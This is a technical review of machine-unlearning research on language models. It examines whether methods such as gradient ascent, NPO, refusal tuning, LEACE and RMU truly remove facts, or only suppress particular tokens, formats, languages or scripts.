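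To see where the lost probability goes, imagine one step of gradient ascent that acts directly on the logits, with step size η. The target v falls by η(1 − p(v)), and every other token i rises by ηp(i). In the soup example, where "pot" has 50%, "saucepan" 10% and "bowl" 2%, a step of size 1 lowers the logit of "pot" by 0.5 and raises those of "saucepan" and "bowl" by 0.1 and 0.02. "Saucepan" was five times as likely as "bowl" and is now 5.4 times as likely. A token ban leaves that ratio alone, so gradient ascent favours the likeliest substitute even more than a ban does. (Real training changes weights that many contexts share, so its side effects are harder to predict.)

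Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this the squeezing effect in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* and found it in practice. One TOFU question asks which language the author Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes in. The original answer was that she writes in English to reach a global audience. After NPO cut the probability of that sentence from 0.98 to 0.06, the model answered "She mainly writes in English."

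English is an easy guess, so this example alone proves little. Li and colleagues also had an AI judge rate how close the models' answers were in meaning to the forgotten ones. The NPO model's answers were much closer than those of a retrained reference model, which could only guess. The researchers also tracked the original model's most probable answers, which tended to be paraphrases of the target. Both gradient ascent and NPO raised the probability of these answers early in training. The effect lasted under NPO, but it faded under gradient ascent because that method later damaged the model so much.

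After unlearning, the token that replaces the suppressed answer depends on which tokens ranked next, as with a token ban. In an example from *ReLearn* (2025), unlearning with NPO made Llama 2's second most likely token its most likely one. Gemma had put most of its probability on one token, and suppressing it spread the probability over random tokens.

### One fact in four formats

If these methods mainly suppress tokens, they should work less well when a question calls for the same fact in different tokens. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, tested this with a benchmark called ORT. They took 200 well-known people and trained two models, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, to forget them. For gradient ascent and NPO they used running text about each person, and for refusal tuning and DPO they used questions and answers. They then asked for the facts in four formats:

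- a plain question
- a sentence with a blank to fill in
- a multiple-choice question, which the model answers with a letter
- a question that the model has to answer one character at a time

The score is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. The table shows how much this probability fell in Llama3, relative to its value before unlearning. The figures in brackets are the falls on the retain set, which should be close to zero.

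| Format | Before | Gradient ascent | NPO | Refusal tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 46% | 42% (8%) | 47% (6%) | 58% (48%) | 49% (33%) |
| Fill in the blank | 77% | 49% (21%) | 53% (21%) | 34% (29%) | 27% (20%) |
| Multiple choice | 71% | 20% (8%) | 20% (7%) | 6% (5%) | 4% (1%) |
| Spelled out | 42% | 15% (4%) | 17% (5%) | 19% (14%) | 12% (6%) |

Gradient ascent and NPO worked about as well on plain questions as on fill-in-the-blank prompts, although neither had trained on questions. They therefore still work in a new format as long as the answer uses the same tokens. They did much worse when the answer was a letter such as "A" or a series of single characters, because training had not made those tokens less likely. Refusal tuning and DPO worked best on plain questions, the format closest to their training data, and had almost no effect on multiple choice.

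#### How far the numbers support this

The drop for refusal tuning from 58% on plain questions to 6% on multiple-choice questions overstates the effect of the format, because the two sets ask about different facts. The multiple-choice questions share their facts with the blanks, so it is fairer to compare their 6% with the 34% on blanks. The spelled-out questions share their facts with the plain ones, so the 58% on plain questions is better compared with the 19% on spelled-out ones.

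Guessing also sets a floor on multiple-choice scores. If each question has four options, guessing gives 25%, and unlearning can remove only the part of the score above that. For Llama3, gradient ascent removed 31% of that part, compared with 20% of the whole score, and refusal tuning removed 9%, compared with 6%. Guessing therefore explains part of the gap for gradient ascent and very little of it for refusal tuning.

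The formats start from different probabilities, and the same change to a logit has a smaller relative effect on an answer that starts at 77% than on one that starts at 46%. Log odds correct for this. Gradient ascent lowered the log odds of plain answers by 0.86 and spelled-out ones by 0.26, and of fill-in-the-blank answers by 1.66 and multiple-choice ones by 0.63. These figures are rough because they come from averages, but the gaps are too large for the starting points to explain.

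Refusal tuning made correct answers to plain questions 58% less likely when they were about people the model was supposed to forget, but also 48% less likely when they were about facts it was supposed to keep (the retain set). Most of the method's apparent success came from making the model less likely to answer questions in that format, whatever the subject. It also lowered Llama3's score on TriviaQA, a test with free-form answers, but hardly affected two multiple-choice tests of general knowledge and truthfulness.

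Mistral's results differ from Llama3's. Gradient ascent cut the probability of Mistral's spelled-out answers by 55% and NPO cut it by 80%, but probabilities on the retain set also fell, by 42% and 72% respectively. Ye and colleagues conclude that most of the effect was general damage.

We can separate the two by measuring how much further the forget set fell than the retain set. For gradient ascent on Mistral, the extra fall is 23% for spelled-out answers and 31% for plain questions. On Llama3, it is 11% for spelled-out answers and 37% for plain questions. Spelled-out answers therefore show clearly less forgetting than plain questions in Llama3, but only slightly less in Mistral. In multiple choice, the extra fall on Mistral is 2%, compared with 30% for fill-in-the-blank questions. The evidence that forgetting fails to carry over is more consistent for multiple choice than for spelled-out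 answers.

ORT's facts about real people come from the models' original training data, so it has no reference model retrained without them. Its results show that forgetting is uneven across formats, but not how unlikely an answer should be in a model that never learned the fact.

### Asking a different question about the same fact

Changing the question can expose a fact even if the format stays the same. In *Erasing Without Remembering*, Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025) tested 13 unlearning methods on rephrased questions, alternative names, reversed questions and questions that need one extra step. For example, a model that has forgotten who Prince Charles's son is should also fail when asked for the birthday of Prince Charles's son. The methods typically erased only the exact expressions used in unlearning.

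In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B to forget 25 facts about the Challenger disaster, using only direct questions such as how many seconds after liftoff the shuttle broke apart. After training with negative preference optimization (NPO), the model still revealed 16% of the facts in reply to direct questions, and 92% in reply to reverse questions such as which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. We would expect this from token suppression, because the training made the model less likely to output "73", and the answer to the reverse question is "Challenger".

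The same training also made the models fail on questions they should have answered. The researchers asked which letter is the first to appear twice in the word "Challenger". The original model correctly answered L, but almost every unlearning method made it give a wrong or meaningless answer. One method, RMU, disrupted the model whenever "Challenger" was capitalized but had no effect when it was in lower case. Because the training tied the forgetting to a spelling, a model can keep knowledge it was meant to lose and also fail on questions it should still be able to answer.

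Unlearning is also weak against questions that reach a fact through another fact. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) reports that such questions often recovered supposedly forgotten facts more easily than direct questions did.

#### Scientific claims

Developers may also want a model to forget a scientific claim that later research has disproved. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) wrote two separate sets of questions about the same claims. They trained a model to forget the answers to one set and then tested it on both. If the training removes the claims, the model's scores on both sets should fall.

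In OLMo-3-7B, gradient ascent with a retain loss lowered the share of exact answers about computer science claims from 94% to 58% on the first set, but only from 89% to 88% on the second. The researchers conclude that current methods suppress surface patterns and not the claims themselves.

Their other results are more mixed. When they trained the same model on the second set instead, its score on that set fell by only 6 points, while its score on the first set, which it wasn't trained on, fell by 16. With claims from retracted papers, training on the second set lowered the score on that set by 41 points and on the first set by 33. Forgetting can therefore carry over to other questions, and it may matter which questions the developer trains on.

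The largest transfer occurred in Llama-3-8B with NPO and a retain loss. Training on one set of questions about medical claims lowered the model's score on that set from 72% to 27% and on the other set from 56% to 15%. But its score on MMLU, a general multiple-choice exam, also fell, from 65% to 47%, so some of the transfer may be a general decline in skill at exam questions. Scores on the study's own retain questions rose, probably because the retain loss trained the model on similar questions, so a retain set that resembles the training data can hide such a decline.

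### Training against paraphrases

A developer who knows that probability moves to paraphrases can suppress those too. Li and colleagues propose two ways to do this. BS-T lowers the target token together with the k tokens that the model currently considers most likely. It minimises

Σⱼ tⱼ log p(j), where t = λq + (1 − λ)e.

Here e puts all its weight on the target token, q is the model's distribution over the top k tokens, and λ sets the balance between them. With k = 3 and λ = 0.5, the step that raised the logit of "saucepan" by 0.1 under gradient ascent raises it by only 0.02. BS-S works on whole answers. It has the model generate high-probability answers and adds them to the forget set, so "She mainly writes in English" would also become a target.

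During training, BS-T and BS-S steadily lowered the probability of the likely alternatives. The gains on TOFU's overall score, which combines forgetting with usefulness, were small. With Llama-3.1-8B, BS-S scored 0.64, compared with 0.63 for NPO and 0.65 for the retrained reference. Standard scores like this may miss the improvement because they depend heavily on wording. In *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026), an AI judge rated the meaning of the answers instead. NPO's answers were fluent but often close to the forgotten ones, while those from BS-T and BS-S differed more in meaning and were still reasonably fluent.

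PerMU, a method from Wang and colleagues, suppresses many answer-related tokens at once without needing a list of paraphrases. It adds random noise to the model's representation of the subject's name, so that the model can no longer retrieve the fact, and measures which tokens become less likely. It then trains the model to make those tokens less likely when the name is intact.

#### Better questions, and a refusal that can start late

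Broader training data can help as much as a better objective. When Peleg and colleagues used NPO to train a model on both direct and reverse questions, each in many wordings, the share of facts it revealed in reply to reverse questions fell from 92% to zero. The reverse questions in the test had new wording, but the model had now been trained on that type of question. Indirect questions were still new to it, and they exposed one fact out of 25 that the direct questions had missed. Peleg and colleagues counted a fact as forgotten only if none of its test questions revealed it, and by that measure 12% of the facts remained, down from 96%.

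Peleg and colleagues also designed an objective, JensUn++, that trains the model to refuse. Ordinary refusal tuning teaches the model to start its answer with a refusal, which doesn't help once the model has started to answer. JensUn++ puts a random number of tokens from the answer to be forgotten into the text and trains the model to switch to the refusal after them. It also trains the model to keep its original probabilities on the retain set.

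They used it to make Llama-3.2-3B forget four topics one after another. Before training, the model revealed 95% of the facts in reply to at least one question. Afterwards it revealed 3%, compared with 29% for NPO on the same data. The figure stayed at 3% when the researchers added role-play, other jailbreaks and questions in French and Spanish. Accuracy on the retain set fell only from 53% to 52%, but accuracy on the facts closest to the forgotten topics fell from 44% to 39%, and from 39% to 29% in a second model, Ministral-3-3B.

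These results show that forgetting doesn't have to depend on the exact wording of the training questions, but the model may still hold the facts, since the objective trains it to refuse. The test is still much stricter than asking one question per fact, and other researchers are adopting similar ones. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) scores each fact by the paraphrase that reveals the most, and *Cascade* (2026) uses eleven prompts per fact, including hints and explicit attempts to extract it.

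### What should count as unlearning?

In a June 2026 position paper, Yoon and colleagues argue that most of these methods shouldn't be called unlearning. They propose reserving the term for removing the influence of a precisely defined forget set, judged against a model retrained without that set. They class refusal tuning, for example, as a form of alignment.

They mainly argue that training data can leave a model with abilities as well as answers. Suppose a company trains a model on another company's worked mathematics solutions without permission and later has to make the model unlearn them. The model could refuse every problem in that collection and still be better at mathematics from having trained on the solutions. It would pass a test limited to those problems. Comparing it with a model retrained without the solutions could reveal the remaining advantage.

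A retrained reference model also helps to interpret leaks. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) tested models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. It took the questions that a model got wrong after unlearning and reordered the options. On the ScienceQA benchmark, the unlearned models answered 25% of these questions correctly in all the other orders, compared with 6% for the reference, so some knowledge had survived. On MMBench, the figures were 9% and 7%, and without the reference the 9% might have looked like surviving knowledge.

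The paper answers several objections to the narrow definition. One is that a company may only care that its model doesn't reveal something. Yoon and colleagues agree that preventing disclosure is often enough, but want researchers to describe it as control of the output. Another is that retraining a large model for every deletion request is too expensive. They accept substitutes, such as a smaller retraining study or a copy of the model saved before it was trained on the data, as long as researchers say what the substitute can't show.

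A harder objection is that a retrained model may be the wrong standard, since it may make up an answer or, as in the Spiderman example, still produce what someone wanted removed. Yoon and colleagues reply that unlearning is meant only to remove the influence of certain data, and that anyone who wants the model to stay silent wants something other than unlearning. Their reply is consistent, but this narrow definition covers a request to forget Stephen King only if someone first decides which documents that includes.

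There seems to be no published reply to the position paper, but the broader use of "unlearning" is well established. Yao and colleagues used the word in 2023 even though they said their goal was not to match a retrained model. Peleg and colleagues did the same for refusals a month after the position paper. Yoon and colleagues themselves consider it a reasonable compromise to keep the word with a qualifier, as in "data unlearning" and "behavior unlearning", provided that each term comes with a stated guarantee and a matching test. That would help readers more than arguing over the word, because they can't tell from "unlearning" alone whether a method has removed the influence of some data, blocked an answer in many wordings or blocked it in one.

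## Does forgetting in one language or script carry over to others?

Developers usually train models to forget in English, but people can question a multilingual model in any of its languages. A token ban on "pot" doesn't block the German "Topf" or the French "marmite", but unlearning in English could carry over to other languages.

If a model stores Stephen King's year of birth once and uses it to answer in every language, removing the fact should remove it in every language, while suppressing its English wording should leave most other languages unaffected. If the model still gives the year in Hindi after unlearning it in English, some of the knowledge must have survived. If the Hindi answer disappears too, the fact may have been removed, but the model may instead have learned to refuse the question or become worse at Hindi.

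### Measuring forgetting in 174 languages and scripts

Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, built the largest test so far, the Cross-Lingual Unlearning Tensor, which covers 174 combinations of language and script. They took small open models from three families (Tiny Aya, Qwen3 and Llama 3) and taught each one about TOFU's invented authors in one of 27 languages. They then made it forget a tenth of the authors in the same language and asked about them in the other languages.

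Their measure, residual access, is

R = (p_unlearned − p_reference) / (p_before − p_reference),

where p is the probability of the correct answer, adjusted for its length, and the reference is the usual retrained one. If the probability was 60% before unlearning and is 25% afterwards, and the reference gives 10%, then R is 15/50, or 30%. Removal is 1 − R. It exceeds 100% if the answer becomes less likely than in the reference.

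The researchers compared three methods. SimNPO is a simplified version of NPO, GradDiff is gradient ascent with a retain loss, and RMU pushes the hidden states for unwanted material towards a random vector. A method could look better because it trained longer, so they stopped each one at the first checkpoint that had closed at least 95% of the gap to the reference in the source language.

| | SimNPO | GradDiff | RMU |
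|---|---|---|---|
| Removal in the source language | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Removal with only the question translated | 91% | 96% | 91% |
| Removal with question and answer translated | 82% | 110% | 64% |
| Other languages with at least 90% removal | 30% | 71% | 18% |
| Access left in the worst language | 49% | 26% | 75% |

In the last two rows, the questions and answers are both in the other language. All three methods achieved nearly complete removal in the source language, but SimNPO and RMU reached 90% removal in fewer than a third of the other languages. GradDiff reached that level in 71% of them, but its average removal of 110% is a sign of over-suppression, so the higher share isn't clear evidence of better forgetting.

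The percentages can make small amounts look large. Teaching a model the facts in one language raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.82 in that language, but by only 0.09 on average when the question and answer were both in another language. Three quarters of the access to a fact the model barely knew in Kannada may be of little use. Translation errors may add to the unevenness, since the questions came from a language model and automatic checks are weak for rare languages. But some common languages are hard too. With RMU, Russian was the worst language for 27 of the 70 models in the ranking, and English for 10.

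#### The same question in two scripts

Forgetting carried over well when only the question changed language, which fits the idea that these methods make particular answer tokens less likely. A separate experiment with Hindi complicates that explanation. Skow and colleagues trained the model to forget using questions spelled in Latin letters, but kept the answers in Devanagari, Hindi's native script. For a question about which genre the author Kalkidan Abera mainly writes in, training lowered the probability of the correct answer from 0.538 to below 0.001 when the question was romanised, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when the same question was in Devanagari.

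The answer had the same tokens both times, so the training had made them unlikely only after a question in a particular script. Over 16 training runs, suppression was stronger when training and test questions used the same script, by a factor of about 400 in the answer's likelihood for SimNPO and nearly 4,000 for RMU.

Changing the script can have a large effect, which is odd because translating the question usually had little. The Hindi runs stopped after 100 training steps instead of at a set level of forgetting, which may explain part of the difference. A test only in romanised Hindi would have missed that the fact remained almost fully available in Devanagari.

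### Uneven and one-sided transfer

Smaller studies from 2026 also find that transfer depends heavily on the pair of languages. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen2.5-7B the TOFU facts in one of five languages (English, Chinese, German, Russian or Turkish). They then used DPO, sometimes in a different language, to train it to refuse questions about a few authors.

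When Xiang and colleagues taught the model the facts in Turkish, it answered 99% of the Turkish questions correctly. Unlearning in English lowered that by 55 points, and unlearning in Russian by 16. When they taught the facts in Chinese, unlearning in any of the other four languages did not lower the Chinese score. They conclude that a shared language family and a shared script both help unlearning carry over. Turkish isn't related to English but uses the Latin alphabet, so the names in the facts probably look much the same in both. A refusal that the model has tied to a name could carry over just because the name looks similar.

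Dehghanpour Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Amnesia*, taught Aya-Expanse 8B facts about authors in ten languages, then made it forget two of the authors in one language. They describe the effect as mostly confined to that language, although some exceptions are large. With one method, unlearning in English reduced the probability of the Russian answers to 38% of its earlier value, and unlearning in Russian reduced that of the English answers to 20%. Unlearning in Farsi reduced the probability of the Arabic answers to 31%, but unlearning in Arabic had little effect on the Farsi answers. Of the factors they tested, similarity in sentence structure best predicted transfer, but it explained only 12% to 16% of the variation (correlations of 0.35 to 0.40).

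The studies disagree about which languages transfer best. Xiang and colleagues found that English was generally the strongest source, and Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, also found better transfer from English than to it. In Aya, however, Russian affected English more than English affected Russian. The researchers used different models, facts and training settings, so there is no reason to expect a fixed ranking of languages.

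Lizzo and Heck also tested their own method, UNLEARN, which finds the directions in the weights that encode the unwanted facts and removes them. Most other methods failed to remove the facts outside the source language or ruined the model, but UNLEARN often succeeded. After English unlearning, Llama 3 passed TOFU's statistical test in Spanish, Italian and romanised Hindi, but failed it in native-script Hindi.

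Native-script Hindi failed by a fairly small margin. A model passes if the test's p-value is above 0.1, and Hindi's was 0.04. Before unlearning, it was less than one in a quadrillion. In a later paper, *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) report that bilingual reviewers accepted between 93% and 99% of the sampled translations in each language, so bad translations are unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

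### One store of facts, several ways to express them

A model can retrieve a fact from a question in one language but fail to express the answer in that language. Xiang and colleagues showed this before any unlearning. After they trained the model on the facts in English, it answered only about 11% of the German questions correctly. When they instructed it to answer the same German questions in English, its score rose by 61 points, so it must have been able to retrieve the facts from the German questions.

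The gain appeared for all 20 language pairs and ranged from 5 to 61 points. Pairs with larger gains also tended to show stronger transfer of unlearning (a correlation of 0.5). This helps explain the Turkish result. The model could answer only 11% of the English questions about facts it had learned in Turkish, but those questions apparently still led it to the same internal information, so training on them could affect the Turkish answers.

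Xiang and colleagues propose that the model represents questions in different languages as similar hidden states in a shared concept space, and converts the result into a particular language only in its later layers. They compared the hidden states for each English question with those for its translations. After unlearning, the states were about as similar as before in the early and middle layers, and differed mainly in the later ones. This suggests that unlearning mostly changed how the model expresses the facts and left much of the shared information in place.

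But as they acknowledge, similar hidden states don't prove that the model is retrieving the same fact. In another of their analyses, the states for Chinese questions before and after unlearning were already clearly separate by layer 10, so the change isn't confined to the model's final layers.

Lizzo and Heck provide more direct evidence because they intervened in the weights. They separated the directions that encode the facts into a part shared by all the languages and a remainder specific to each language. When they removed the shared part, the model passed the forgetting test in every language and stayed useful. When they removed one language's remainder, the model forgot the facts almost only in that language. A model therefore seems to store a fact as a large shared part and smaller parts tied to a language or script, rather than in a single store. Unlearning can remove some of these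 parts without the others.

Telling a model to switch languages doesn't always recover more forgotten facts. Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, found that it made such facts harder to get out of Llama-3.1-8B. They had taught the model the facts in all ten test languages, so it could already express them in the language of the question, and switching only made the task harder. Switching also worsened its answers about facts it was supposed to keep. Switching seems to help mainly when a model has learned a fact in one language and is asked about it in another.

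### Telling transfer from damage

If a model stops answering a question in other languages, that is evidence of forgetting only if it can still answer similar questions in those languages. Shao and colleagues designed their benchmark, CLLPU, to check this. They paired each fact to be forgotten with a fact of the same kind that the model should keep. For example, a question about Hurricane Helene is paired with one about Hurricane Milton, another Atlantic storm of 2024. They then had the model unlearn the facts to be forgotten in one language at a time, and tested it on both sets of facts in all ten languages.

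The table shows how closely the answers matched the correct ones, averaged over the ten source languages. The score, ROUGE-L, ranges from 0 to 1 and is based on the words that two texts share in the same order.

| | Facts to forget, source language | Facts to forget, other languages | Matched facts to keep, source language | Matched facts to keep, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
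| Retrained reference | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| NPO | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| SimNPO | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Gradient ascent wiped out the matched facts along with the unwanted ones, so its apparently near-perfect transfer is misleading. In the source language, NPO removed the unwanted facts and kept nearly all of the matched ones. In the other nine languages, the score for the unwanted facts fell by 85%, but the score for the matched facts also fell by 49%. The larger drop for the unwanted facts shows that some of the transfer is real, but a good deal of it is general damage. This is probably because the researchers trained the model to keep the matched facts only in the source language.

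Averages also hide how much the results depend on which language is used for unlearning. When Shao and colleagues used gradient ascent with a retain loss in Bengali, English answers about the unwanted facts still scored 0.519, but Bengali answers scored only 0.009 when the same method was used in English.

A general test can miss this kind of damage. Shao and colleagues also tried to confine forgetting to a single language, but none of their six methods succeeded. After gradient ascent, the model still scored 79% on a multilingual reading test, close to its original 81%, but its score on the matched facts in the source language fell from 0.83 to 0.08.

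The evidence from Aya also leaves unclear whether forgetting transferred between languages or the model was damaged more generally. Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues report that the pattern of losses across languages on the retain set mirrored the pattern on the forget set. In one of their examples, an invented author had won the Prix Goncourt, a French literary prize. After unlearning in English, the model made up a different prize when asked in English but still named the Prix Goncourt when asked in French. After unlearning in French, it kept repeating part of a name when asked in French, and its English answer named a garbled "Mahfouz Award". The researchers count this as stronger transfer from French to English, but the English answer looks at least partly like the output of a damaged model.

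#### Stereotypes

Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues got much more consistent transfer when they targeted stereotypes about nationalities. They trained the model in English to choose "Unknown" on multiple-choice questions such as which nationality a wealthy person has. It then chose stereotyped answers less often in all ten languages.

This is useful for changing how a model behaves, but it doesn't show that the model lost the stereotypes. The training taught it a preferred answer, which it could apply in any language in which it understood the question. The comparison with the TOFU facts is also loose because the tests differ in format. Still, suppression can evidently carry over to many languages.

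### Unlearning in several languages at once

An obvious remedy is to train the model to forget in every language it knows. In *Knowledge Beyond Language*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) taught Llama-3.1-8B facts about 200 invented people in eight languages, then trained it to forget some of those people in all eight. To check whether the model forgot consistently across languages, they took the facts it no longer gave in one language and counted how many it still gave in each of the others. They call the average over the other languages the Knowledge Persistence Score.

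After unlearning 1% of the people with NPO, the model still gave an average of 15% of the facts that seemed forgotten in one language when asked in the other seven. After it unlearned 3% of the people, the average was 37%. The result depends a lot on which language a developer checks first. Of the facts that seemed forgotten in English, 17% survived in other languages, compared with 44% for Hebrew or Tamil. Some facts also survived in Spanish and Afrikaans, which the researchers had not used for teaching or unlearning. Lucky guesses may account for part of these figures, since the score isn't compared with that of a model retrained without these people.

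Skow and colleagues tried the same remedy on models that had learned the facts in six languages. After unlearning in English alone, the models still fully revealed 55% of the answers they were meant to forget across the six languages. Unlearning in all six reduced this to 14% but raised the share of gibberish from 3% to 17%. The damage to facts the models should have kept was nearly the same in both cases.

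Since translating every deletion request is expensive, they also developed COVER, which picks a few source languages that should affect the rest. It runs harmless questions and their translations through the model before any unlearning. For a source language s and another language t, it computes a margin M(s,t), which is how much more similar a question's hidden states are to those of its own translation than to those of the closest unrelated question. In the simplest version, a set S of source languages gets the score

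F(S) = average over every t outside S of the largest M(s,t) for any s in S.

COVER gives a set of source languages a high score if each remaining language has at least one close partner in the set. The full version also learns from the results of earlier unlearning runs, though for two of the three model families it chose the same languages as the simple version. With three source languages out of six, COVER's choice left 8% to 27% less residual access in the other three than an average choice did. In the best case, residual access was 29% instead of 39%. On human-translated news articles, the reduction was at most 6%. Choosing the languages well helps, but a good deal of access remains in the languages left out.

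Adding languages to the training or the test also can't cover every form of a fact, because capable models can express it in ciphers and other encodings. Lizzo and Heck accept that a developer may be able to afford testing in only one language. They argue that the developer can then claim only that the model has forgotten the fact in that test, and should state which languages, scripts and wordings the test included.

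## Does editing internal representations reach the concept?

Most of the unlearning methods discussed so far make particular answer tokens less likely. Editing the hidden states instead takes effect before the model computes token probabilities. If such an edit removes whatever makes the model likely to name a cooking vessel, "saucepan" and the German "Topf" should become less likely along with "pot".

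Anthropic's researchers showed in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) that an internal edit can change more than the word it targets. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". A token ban on "rabbit" would have left "His hunger was like a starving" in place and changed only what followed.

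The edit therefore reached the model's plan for the line, which a token ban can't do. But features for "habit" were also active at the line break, so the model switched to its next choice of rhyme, much as it switches to its next choice of token under a ban. The edit also applied only while the model wrote that line, and the model's weights still held everything it had learned about rabbits.

### Erasing a direction

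HeadEdit deletes the directions along which good and bad answers differ most. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) instead starts from the requirement that no linear probe can detect the concept in the edited hidden states. A linear probe scores a hidden state by a weighted sum of its numbers.

They proved that this condition holds exactly when the average hidden state is the same with and without the concept. Equal averages are sufficient because a linear reader's average score for a group of states depends only on the group's average state. The usual training losses are convex, so a reader can't lower its average loss by spreading its scores around their average. When the groups have the same average state, a linear reader therefore does no better than one that gives every state the same score.

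To make the averages equal, LEACE replaces each hidden state h with

h′ = h − A⁺PA(h − μ).

Here μ is the average hidden state over all the data. The matrix A rescales the states so that they vary equally in every direction (whitening), P keeps only the directions correlated with the concept after this rescaling, and A⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a concept either present or absent, P keeps a single direction. Of all the linear edits that meet the condition, this one moves the hidden states the least in average squared distance.

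Belrose and colleagues erased gender from the hidden states that BERT, an older language model, computes for short biographies. Linear classifiers could then do no better than guess a person's gender, but their accuracy in predicting professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

They also erased information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, at every layer of several larger models. LLaMA-7B's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. The model evidently relies on the information that LEACE erased. But parts of speech matter in every sentence, and the researchers ask for tests on much narrower concepts. Someone who wants to remove "Paris" would need such a test.

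#### Why nonlinear readers escape the guarantee

Suppose one number in the hidden state is 0 when a concept is absent and +1 or −1, equally often, when it is present. The average is 0 in both cases, so LEACE has nothing to remove. A linear probe trained in the usual way will give every state the same score, but a probe that squares the number will detect the concept every time. The layers of a language model are not linear, so they can detect the concept in a similar way.

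Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, found that information erased at one layer of DINOv2, a vision model, could still be recovered. They trained the model to tell water birds from land birds while LEACE, applied at layer 9, erased whether the background was land or water. A new linear probe at that layer scored 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing, but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. Two layers later, linear probes could read the background again. LEACE had equalised the average states for land and water, but the states still varied along different directions, and the next layers turned that into a difference in averages. They trained the whole model with LEACE in place, which can strengthen this kind of hidden code, so less of the erased information might be recoverable in a language model without further training.

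Linear erasure is sometimes enough. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) used LEACE to remove syntax from models trained to translate and to convert sentences into logical forms. The effect on performance indicated that most of the syntactic information the models used was encoded linearly, so the leak in DINOv2 doesn't show that every concept will survive linear erasure.

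He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that the guarantee also holds exactly only for the data used to compute A, P and μ. They show a further problem with concepts that tend to occur together. They used LEACE to try to remove the presence of a chest tube from numerical representations of chest X-rays while keeping the signs of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with such a tube. Afterwards, the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. They prove that when two properties are correlated, any edit that hides one from linear readers overall must either destroy the linear signal for the other or leave the first detectable within groups defined by the other. Concepts in text, such as Paris and France, are often correlated too.

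#### Erasing against every reader

Some methods try to stop nonlinear readers as well. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train one network to turn a hidden state h into an erased version z, and another to rebuild h from z and the concept's value c. The training minimises

‖h − rebuilt h‖² + λ · (statistical dependence between z and c).

Because the second network receives c separately, z doesn't have to contain it. If the reconstruction is perfect and z is fully independent of c, no method can recover the concept from z, and z keeps all the other information. The proof assumes that the concept is independent of that other information, which is rarely true of real text, and training only approximates perfect reconstruction and full independence. In one comparison, classifiers still identified gender correctly about 63% of the time with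 Llama-3.2-1B and about 56% of the time, close to chance, with BERT.

Belrose and colleagues suspect that no edit can stop every nonlinear classifier from recovering a concept without damaging the representation, unless the edit draws on detailed knowledge of how the data arose. In the worst case, the representation could contain the information in encrypted form.

Turning down a direction without removing it gives even less protection. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) shows that a new linear reader can compensate by increasing its weights. It also warns that lower linear readability doesn't mean the semantic information is absent.

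### Pushing hidden states towards noise

Instead of locating a concept's direction, a developer can scramble the hidden states for any text about the unwanted subject. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which does this by further training. RMU and its successors minimise losses of the form

‖h(x_f) − t‖² + α‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²,

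averaged over a forget set of texts x_f and a retain set of texts x_r. Here h is the hidden state at a chosen layer of the model in training, and h₀ is the same state in the original model. The first term pulls the states for unwanted texts towards a target t, and the second holds the other states in place. In RMU, t is a long vector in a random direction.

The direction has to stay the same throughout training. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested a close variant on Zephyr-7B, an open model. Training with a fixed random direction lowered the model's score on WMDP's questions about hazardous biology and computer security from 54.4% to 26.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. When the direction changed at every step, the pulls largely cancelled out and the score fell only to 53.1%.

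Later versions of RMU change the target. Adaptive RMU adjusts the target's length to the size of the original hidden states. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SRMU, which gives each number in the hidden state its own weight, so that training mainly moves the numbers that are more active on the forget set than on the retain set. The paper compares the three methods on Zephyr-7B, with a retain set of either general encyclopedia text or text from the same field as the forget set. MMLU is the general multiple-choice exam.

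| | WMDP, general retain set | MMLU | WMDP, same-field retain set | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7% | 58.5% | 54.7% | 58.5% |
| RMU | 28.4% | 56.9% | 44.8% | 51.9% |
| Adaptive RMU | 26.0% | 55.0% | 43.5% | 51.2% |
| SRMU | 27.2% | 57.1% | 37.7% | 52.5% |

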